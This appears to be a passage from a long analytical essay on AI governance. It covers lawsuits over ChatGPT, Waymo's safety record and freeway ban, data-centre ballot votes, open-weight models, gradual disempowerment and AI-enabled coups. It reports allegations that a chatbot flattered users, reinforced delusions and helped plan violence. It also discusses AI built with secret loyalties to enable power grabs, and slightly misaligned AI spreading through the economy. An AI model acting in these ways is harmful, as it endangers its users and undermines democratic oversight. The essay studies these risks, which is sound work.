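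Such episodes have not had the consequences many people predicted. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor listed AI election manipulation among the risks that experts had widely called imminent but that had "not materialized". In their earlier essay, they also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. That prediction does not cover most political persuasion, because changing one's vote requires almost no personal sacrifice.

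Narayanan and Kapoor noted in the same guide that the harms that did surprise most observers came from chatbots that flatter their users. Several states have since sued over that behaviour.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Chatbots have drawn a faster response from state governments than social media feeds did. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", and in August it had introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with parental controls.

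Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as award penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its developer can show that it is aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with protecting teenagers and shows how a case about a consumer product can become a way to regulate AI more generally.

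Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, 17 years after Facebook launched its news feed. The earlier case probably helped the states move faster this time. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the eight states' suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would hope for, because expectations that took years to form around social media now apply to chatbots.

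Harm is also easier to attribute to a chatbot than to a social media feed. A feed mostly shows posts that other people wrote, whereas OpenAI's model writes half of a ChatGPT conversation, and a lawyer can read the transcript to a jury. The transcript does not prove that the conversation caused what the user did next, since someone who confides in a chatbot about suicide may already have been in danger. But it gives a court far more evidence than a list of posts someone scrolled past.

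The response may be slower than it appears. The claims are still allegations, and a court order could be years away. The coalition is also much smaller than the one against Meta, and seven of its eight members are Republicans. More importantly for structural risk theorists, the suits rely on harm to individual users. If millions of people slowly came to hold more similar opinions because they asked the same few chatbots for advice, no single user's transcript would show the damage.

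### Governance as an information loop

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues try to describe harms of this kind precisely enough for researchers to study them. Following an older tradition in political science, they treat government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens tell institutions what they want by voting, protesting, suing or writing to an agency. Institutions then process these demands, for example through parliamentary debates or court rulings. In the feedback stage, institutions announce and explain their decisions, which gives citizens a basis for objecting or changing their demands.

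The loop works only if each stage influences the next. For example, an election has little value if officials ignore the result, and people can't make much use of a right of appeal if they can't find out why an official refused their claim. The draft names seven ways in which AI could weaken these connections and identifies which of them better alignment could reduce.

| Threat | How it works | Role of alignment |
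|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on similar models express a narrower range of ideas | Current methods contribute to it |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots that flatter their users harden the views those users already hold | Current methods contribute to it |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read and judge | Alignment does not remove it |
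| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check | Alignment does not remove it |
| Unauditable authority | AI decisions are too opaque or too numerous for anyone to oversee | Better alignment could help |
| Normative centralisation | A government that buys an AI system also takes on values its developer built in | Current methods contribute to it |
| Power concentration | AI replaces people's work and participation, so they lose their leverage | Alignment does not remove it |

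An agency's request for public comments shows how this can happen without any wrongdoing. Suppose the agency checks everyone's identity, and every comment comes from a real citizen. Officials have long treated a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows or cares a great deal about the subject. Once most people use AI to write their letters, officials lose that sign. They can no longer tell strong feeling from a passing interest, and they may misjudge what the public wants, even though every comment is genuine and lawful.

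Power concentration is close to gradual disempowerment, and the draft cites Kulveit and colleagues. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that none of their mechanisms requires AI to automate human work completely, which makes their argument harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. A reader who rejects the central premise of gradual disempowerment because they expect people to keep their jobs could still believe that AI will overload courts and agencies.

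The draft is much less informative about how large these effects are. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven are already visible to some degree, but a visible effect can be small. The research on feeds is a useful warning. When researchers tested the idea that algorithms divide people, which had seemed plausible for years, they mostly found effects that were modest or too small to detect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also grant that making writing and analysis easier could help institutions. An agency could use AI to group thousands of similar comments and pick out the few that contain new evidence.

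### Whether a late response is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires institutions to respond before the damage becomes permanent, but not necessarily quickly. The history of the car suggests that even a very late response can work. Several decades of weak regulation led to many deaths, but the crashes did not make it harder for Congress to pass a safety law. If anything, each one gave legislators another reason to do so.

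Harm to public debate differs from other harms because legislators and regulators learn about problems through that debate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that making individual models safe achieves little without working institutions to decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. On their account, AI could weaken the institutions that would have to regulate it. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on the same idea, since each harm reduces society's ability to correct the next.

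Social media is the best available test, and so far it gives some support to each side. Allcott and colleagues note that hostility between American voters reached a record high in 2020. Yet three years later, 42 attorneys general from both parties sued Meta together. Whatever feeds had done to political debate, they had not prevented governments from defending children. The United States has had no comparable response to the feeds' effect on politics. The reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave still apply, because researchers still disagree about the cause and nobody can point to a particular victim.

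Late responses therefore have a reasonable record where a court can identify who was harmed, but almost no record where it cannot. Cases without identifiable victims will become easier to judge as agencies try to regulate AI's effects on their own work. Suppose a US agency proposes to restrict AI-written comments. It would normally have to invite public comments on that proposal too, and opponents could use AI to send hundreds of thousands. If officials sorted through them and finished the rule a year late, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence would look justified. But the comments could also delay the rule until the agency gave up, in which case the harm would have prevented the response to it.

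## Resistance to self-driving cars and data centres

Kulveit and colleagues argue that anyone who won't replace people with AI will lose their place to someone who will. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to punish firms that automate carelessly, and regulators to deal with the cases the market misses. Both claims could be true, because a taxi company can lose business either by crashing its cars or by paying drivers when its rivals don't. Self-driving taxis test both claims. Voters in dozens of American communities opposed data centres in November 2026, which tests whether people can slow AI down without losing out to places that welcome it.

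### How races over safety start and end

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI arms race as competing companies, governments or armies deploying increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight and control. The danger is that riskier competitors drive out safer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are less concerned with races to develop new methods, because they think harm arises mainly when people put a system to use.

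Races to skimp on safety end, as they did in meatpacking, once regulators make companies bear the consequences of their carelessness. Until then, a plant gains little from spending more on safety, because shoppers can't inspect it and job applicants can't easily find out how often its machines injure people. Regulators can inspect plants, make them liable for injuries, or require labels that tell customers what they can't see for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to differ by sector and want each sector's regulator to handle its own. In aviation, for example, AI has had to meet existing safety standards.

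Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to countries. US state legislatures considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens, despite talk of a race with China. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win. In 2025 they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI, although the rhetoric about developing models was heated.

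Rules of this kind make careless firms pay for accidents, but they don't change the cost of employing people. A factory with no workers could pass every safety inspection if it had no accidents. The race that worries Kulveit and colleagues could therefore continue even after regulators ended the one that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Whether safety made Waymo successful

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI is a comparison of four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and published safety data voluntarily. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety culture. By the time the essay appeared in 2025, Uber had sold its unit, Cruise was about to close and Waymo led the market. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused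 much of this difference.

Waymo's record has held up since then. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, so its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer over that distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

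Much less evidence supports the comparison between companies. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses how far its cars drive without a person. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 89 Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report, but could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise. The claim that Waymo was safer than its rivals therefore depends on reputations, individual accidents and what regulators did about them.

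The reported figures on Tesla's robotaxis, for example, show little about whether they are safer than human drivers. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports what the company told investors in July. At the benchmark rate Waymo uses for human drivers, they would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and have roughly a one-in-four chance of having none, so they could have matched Tesla's record with a little luck. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described eight crashes in the two months since Tesla launched a service with its fully autonomous Cybercab. That count also shows little without the mileage and the severity of each crash.

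Even if Waymo is the safest company, it may be ahead for other reasons. It began in 2009 as a Google project and did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020. Few companies could have paid for so many years of development with so little revenue. Alphabet's money may explain both Waymo's caution and its success, and a poorer company with the same attitude to safety might have gone bankrupt. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand when it stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in 2024.

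Cruise is still the best evidence that safety matters commercially. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise never recovered its position. Tesla has fared better so far. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's taxis drove further than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, although Waymo was driving seven times as far nationally. The four companies show that a serious accident can ruin a business when a regulator has the power to close it. They don't yet show that a cautious company will beat an aggressive one that avoids such an accident.

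### California's freeway ban

In November 2026 California used that power against Waymo, the market leader. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure on Highway 101. Another had appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the restriction would last until Waymo corrected the problem.

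Nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and no car hit anything there, as Waymo pointed out in a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV acted on the danger without waiting for a death. Waymo then went further than the order required by pausing freeway driving in all five areas where it had been using freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which are outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A company that depends on permits in many places has a strong reason to look careful in all of them, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect the threat of losing a licence to work.

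The ban also came after an earlier fix had failed. In May, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to correct the fault. Waymo's impressive injury figures were little help in predicting that the problem would return, because the human benchmark behind them excludes freeways.

Self-driving cars are unusually easy to regulate. Anyone nearby can see a taxi in a closed lane, and one driver's video of the encounter with the highway patrol spread widely on social media. The DMV could also change Waymo's permit within days. By contrast, people rejected by a hiring program may not know that a program was involved, let alone how it treated other applicants, and most employers don't need a permit to use one. Even for cars, IIHS concludes that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor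 a large expansion. Regulators will have less information about many other uses of AI, and less control over them, as is already the case with social media feeds.

The DMV's rules also do nothing to keep drivers in work. The agency assesses whether a car is safe, and each improvement makes it easier for Waymo to replace more drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of automation to deter people from giving up too much human control. In this industry, those risks may have the opposite effect, because systems that need an alert person behind the wheel have dangers of their own. IIHS notes that drivers who supervise partial automation tire of watching and often trust it too much. A regulator who cares only about crashes might therefore prefer a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

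Kulveit and colleagues would expect a taxi firm that kept its human drivers to lose business once driverless rides became cheaper. The safety evidence does not contradict this. Some people will keep jobs supervising fleets remotely, but one supervisor can watch several cars, so there will be fewer of these jobs than there were drivers.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

Taxi drivers have little power to stop Waymo, but a town's residents can refuse to host the data centres that AI companies need. These are large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures included bans and temporary moratoriums. The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes, according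 to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026), and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Voters opposed data centres for mostly local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills and land use among them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and describes the results as part of a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. People who vote against a data centre because of noise and higher electricity bills are not necessarily voting against AI in offices or government, but they still slow AI down if enough of them win.

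Forty local defeats are few in a country with more than 38,000 county, city and township governments. The votes also took place where opponents had organised, so they are a poor guide to what other communities would do. A company that one town turns away can look for another, but it needs land and a large supply of power, and the best sites may already be taken. For now, the defeats probably make projects slower and more expensive.

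Moving a project can also leave a town with some of the costs it voted to avoid. If a data centre is built in the next county and raises electricity prices across a shared grid, the town that refused it pays more and receives none of the tax revenue. The town is then in much the same position as a firm that refuses to automate. But the town can hold out much longer, because it gives up only some revenue, while a firm that keeps losing customers to cheaper rivals will close.

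State governments could do more. Ruddock (2026) explains in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that data centres featured in Democratic campaigns in Texas, from the Senate race downwards. The senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, an exemption that could cost nearly $3.3 billion. Repeal would affect every project in one of the largest states, but the decision belongs to the Texas legislature, where a US senator has no vote. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, who had urged her predecessor to stop construction until legislators could pass restrictions, will soon be able to try this herself.

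Local opposition has limited a technology nationally before. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the dangers of nuclear power fell on the places near the plants, and that the resulting backlash in many countries is generally thought to have severely hobbled the industry. Opposition could limit data centres in the same way, but an AI model can serve people on another continent, whereas a nuclear plant has to be connected to its customers by a power grid. American voters might therefore push some of the construction abroad and still have their employers replace them with AI.

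### Opposition in the gradual scenarios

According to the philosopher Petr Jedlička, votes like these are largely missing from the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit's group. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička accuses both of including only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaving out negative feedback, which works against a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. A society would provide negative feedback if it grew alarmed at losing jobs and passed laws to protect them.

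Jedlička traces the omission to the systems approach that both accounts use. This approach describes how the economy, culture and the state affect one another, but largely leaves out people who organise, quarrel and change their minds. Jedlička therefore considers the scenarios technologically deterministic even though they discuss society at length. He uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people must then decide whether to walk through.

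People also respond to what they expect, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who believe that automation will soon make them unemployable might strike or vote for new parties while their jobs are still safe. Jedlička calls a sudden break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity", to distinguish it from the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in AI development.

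The charge is too sweeping in one respect, because Kasirzadeh accepts that societies can partly recover from individual shocks, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people could vote to protect their jobs, though they expect that defence to weaken. The two sides disagree about how strong the opposition would be and whether it would come early enough.

The data-centre votes are good evidence for Jedlička on both points. People organised within a few years of the AI boom, while they still had jobs and votes that counted, and they won almost everywhere they tried. However, the votes don't show that opposition will grow as fast as the harm does, or that it will aim at the right target. Conflict is also not always a brake in Jedlička's own account. Jedlička warns that some of the most consequential disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, and a frightened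 society can make bad decisions quickly.

### Checkpoints that can fail together

Slow change gives opponents more than one chance to act. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse this idea as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", one of three arguments that they consider common in popular media but neglected by academics. According to this argument, AI would have to pass through many stages before it could destroy humanity, and people could notice the danger at any stage and stop it. The argument is strongest when change is gradual, because a sudden leap to superintelligence would remove most of the stages.

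Suppose people have a 30% chance of stopping the danger at each of ten checkpoints. If the chances are independent, the probability of failing every time is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so even unreliable institutions would together offer good protection. Waymo's year follows this pattern on a small scale. The measures that the DMV and the company took after May did not work, but the regulator had another chance in November and acted before anyone was hurt.

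The calculation changes if one cause can disable all the checkpoints. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI companies gain so much influence over government that no intervention succeeds, and that otherwise the chances are as before. The probability that every intervention fails rises from 3% to about 22%, and adding a hundred checkpoints would reduce it only to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether the people at each checkpoint depend on the same thing, as well as how many checkpoints there are.

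Swoboda and colleagues treat existential risk mainly as the risk of extinction from accidents, misuse or AI systems with harmful goals. People may agree that they want to stop these. Agreement is harder to reach on gradual disempowerment, because each stage can look like progress. A regulator reviewing one stage might see a safer car or a quicker benefits office and approve it.

Kulveit's 2025 essay *Shell Games and Flinches* replies to people who expect one institution to rescue another. He describes conversations in which the problem keeps moving out of sight, like the pea in a shell game. Someone who worries that people will lose their place in the economy hears that the state can tax AI and share out the money. If they ask why the state would go on serving people it no longer needs, they hear that voters or public opinion will insist on it. If they ask how public opinion will stay independent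 when AI produces most of the culture, the answer returns to laws or consumer choice. Each answer assumes that some other institution still works, but AI is putting pressure on all of them at once.

This objection to treating the checkpoints as independent also applies to data centres. A local government can restrict them freely while it gets little money from them, but Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, already depends on them for a large share of its tax revenue. To send them away, it would have to find that money elsewhere or cut services. Residents who rely on its schools might vote to keep the data centres even if they disliked them.

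Kulveit's reply shows that a rescue can fail, not that every rescue will. The same kind of pressure can affect institutions to very different degrees. California's DMV does not depend on Waymo for its budget, and in November voters in 40 communities did not depend on data centres enough to accept them. Someone who expects checkpoints to work should therefore be able to name an institution that has little to gain from the change it is supposed to stop. Kulveit's side should be able to say which institutions will lose that independence first. His view would gain support if state legislatures started overturning the local bans after lobbying by technology companies.

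### Laboratories that asked for a slower race

The companies developing the most advanced AI have also tried to resist competitive pressure, and in 2026 several of their leaders said they needed the government's help. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

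Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes, among other things, making a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Any company could do this voluntarily, but it would lose up to three months to rivals that did not, and might also lose customers and researchers. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, kept competing despite his concern, and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

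Leaders of some of the world's most valuable companies say they are under the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is strong evidence for it. But leaders of large companies can have other reasons for wanting rules. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Expensive testing can keep smaller competitors out. The proposed wait is harder to explain this way, because it would first delay whichever company had built a much stronger model.

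Narayanan and Kapoor can also claim the episode as evidence. They argue that it takes a regulator to end a race over safety, and the laboratories were asking for one. But the laboratories compete to develop models as well as to deploy them, and the essay worries less about races to develop them. The laboratories also compete across borders, and no regulator has the power over all of them that California's DMV has over Waymo. An American law could impose Amodei's wait on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but laboratories in China would have to observe it only if their own government agreed.

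## Control of the strongest models

Any authority strong enough to make every laboratory slow down could also decide who gets the strongest models, and when. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that kind of power and want many people to have capable AI. People who expect a superintelligence tend to want only a few, closely monitored developers. Structural risk theorists have reason to distrust both approaches, because most people could lose their influence either to a few powerful owners of AI or through competition among many owners.

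### The case against nonproliferation

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list several nonproliferation policies, including export controls on hardware or software, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model.) Narayanan and Kapoor see why such policies appeal to someone who fears a superintelligence, because a government can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands.

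They doubt that governments could enforce the limits. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a rich company or a state can easily afford to train a leading model. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. To keep powerful AI scarce, governments would need ever harsher restrictions and unprecedented international cooperation.

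Scarcity would also create single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms targeted Microsoft Windows because so many machines ran it. A society that had counted on keeping models scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked the weights. Fewer developers would also mean less competition, and only those developers' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

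Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation could help bring about the danger it is meant to prevent. Developers who distrust users may leave safety decisions to the model. To judge whether a request is malicious, the model then needs more information, such as the user's search history, and more freedom to act on what it finds. That adds to the model's power, which is what they want to limit. The argument works against safety measures that rely on the model's judgement, but it has less force against export controls, which give the model no new access.

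Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a ban on open models on moral grounds. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and anyone who finds superintelligence implausible can reject the beliefs behind a ban. But someone who believes that open release could kill her might say that she never agreed to that risk either. The principle is defensible, but it isn't neutral between these two people because it favours leaving people free to build.

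### Open models and the limits of export controls

Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones, but sometimes only by months. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, so comparisons between public models understate the gap.

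Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to doubt that one country could enforce nonproliferation. An American ban on open weights would not stop Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, from publishing theirs. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because training a leading model takes many of them and few companies can make them. But such controls can also encourage a black market and speed up Chinese chip-making, as Kilian's example of the chip restrictions showed.

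Even a short gap between closed and open models has some value. Suppose a closed model learns to find a kind of software flaw that earlier models missed, and open models match it six months later. Software developers then have six months to repair those flaws before anyone can download a tool for finding them. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that developers already have to rely on AI to find and patch weaknesses fast enough. Restricting a model therefore helps most if the people who maintain important software can use it during that time.

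Narayanan and Kapoor think bug-finding AI tends to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first, and that restricting it would be counterproductive unless it stops favouring them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* similarly treats open-weight models as a protection against concentrated power, but one that needs robust defences against misuse.

### Resilience and the remedies for gradual disempowerment

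Narayanan and Kapoor take their account of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with harm before the technology is in use. Narayanan and Kapoor think these approaches suit AI poorly because nobody can identify most of its risks that early. Liability makes someone pay afterwards, but courts may struggle to establish what caused the harm, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work. Resilience does not depend on predicting the exact harm.

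They sort resilience measures into four groups. The table sets these beside the closest remedies in "Gradual Disempowerment".

| Group of measures | Examples from Narayanan and Kapoor | Closest remedies from Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Faster and more representative democratic processes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Measures of how much influence people keep over the economy, culture and the state |
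| Defences that help in any future | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Better tools for forecasting |
| Spreading power over AI | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | AI delegates that act for individual people |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect these policies to help whatever AI becomes. They hope people with very different views of AI can agree on them, and in late 2025 they agreed on some policies with the *AI 2027* team, which wrote a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. The fourth group could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

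Kulveit and colleagues start by proposing measurements, such as tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, so that governments can see how much of the economy still runs on human work. They also propose strengthening people's influence. For example, an AI delegate might read a planning application on a resident's behalf, object to it and negotiate with the developer's AI, all faster than any resident could.

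Other proposals in "Gradual Disempowerment" would limit AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such limits give up economic value, and that the more value they give up, the harder companies will try to evade them. A country that acts alone may also fall behind. They conclude that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

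AI-as-normal-technology authors and structural risk theorists both want stronger democratic institutions and better evidence about how organisations use AI. They also partly agree about taxes, since Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

The two groups disagree more about human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control, but they warn against laws that classify decisions only as fully automated or not. Such a law could impose the same burdens on a carefully monitored system as on one that nobody watches, which would discourage firms from developing better methods of oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help AI spread through training, open data and a more reliable electricity grid. Kulveit and colleagues have reason to worry about these policies, because successful adoption can leave an institution less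 dependent on people.

The "no regret" measures would also detect some problems better than others. Early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblowers help when something fails or someone does wrong. But when a benefits office replaces its last caseworker with an accurate AI system, there is no incident to report or wrongdoing to expose. Kulveit and colleagues' statistics could show the change, though legislators would still have to decide whether it mattered.

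### Rule by a few people

Some researchers who share many of Kulveit and colleagues' concerns think a small group of people would keep its power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that somebody would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the owners of capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. Most people might lose their economic power, but it would pass to the owners.

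The post makes a similar argument about culture and the state. AI might produce almost everything people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to pay for. Political power would lie with perhaps a few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If developers had solved alignment, those leaders could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who broke it. The post's guess is that, with alignment solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

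This is a serious challenge to the claim that even owners and presidents would have to obey the machines or fall behind. But small groups of powerful people have failed to cooperate before. The rulers of Britain, Germany and Russia in 1914 were cousins who wrote to one another, yet they failed to prevent the war, and two of them lost their thrones as a result. Better advice might have helped them, but it would not have removed the fear that a rival would mobilise first.

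The post also tries to tell the most convincing story in which everyone loses power. In that story, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop leading models, and hundreds more adapt them for particular customers. The AI systems are slightly misaligned and pursue some aims that nobody values, but they are not trying to seize power. Firms that deploy them gain an advantage. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, and many prefer an AI that plays down the danger. Cautious people keep some wealth for a while, but their share shrinks. The story requires imperfect alignment and many competitors.

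Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has concentrated on the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AI that others rely on, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. One remedy it discusses is giving several independent groups the means to stop a coup.

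Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the Forethought paper, doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries will automatically work at the speed of AI. A leader with a vast AI workforce might outpace the legislature and courts, and elections would continue but might no longer matter much.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter that November, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because the company's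 government could see the danger and has the means to intervene.

Someone who sees a 40% chance that both those assumptions will come true should multiply 0.4 by 0.23, which adds about 9 percentage points to their overall estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would put much less weight on the first assumption because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They also reject this way of estimating risk. An insurer can base a probability on many past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate one from the rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable basis for predicting the effects of AI. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide and combine intuition with a simple model that itself relies on intuition.

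The ranking may therefore be more useful than the 23% figure. It highlights partnerships between governments and AI companies, and in it the state's power over those companies counts as both a protection and part of the danger. The US government clearly demonstrated that power in June 2026.

### The US government's control over releases

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Two months earlier Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the government's new framework. If it did, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other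 trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

The order ruled out using this process as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took this exclusion as a sign that people who favour faster AI development were still in charge. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order had the structure of a workable system and regretted that it was voluntary. Others already suspected that companies would have little choice. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order's general approach but warned that the review could become gatekeeping that favoured established companies.

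Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another of Anthropic's most advanced models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as a halt to foreign use, but it caused Americans to lose access too. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, explaining that the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

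The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, makes the same case in the legal publication Lawfare. From the political right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, calling the order an involuntary system of preapproval.

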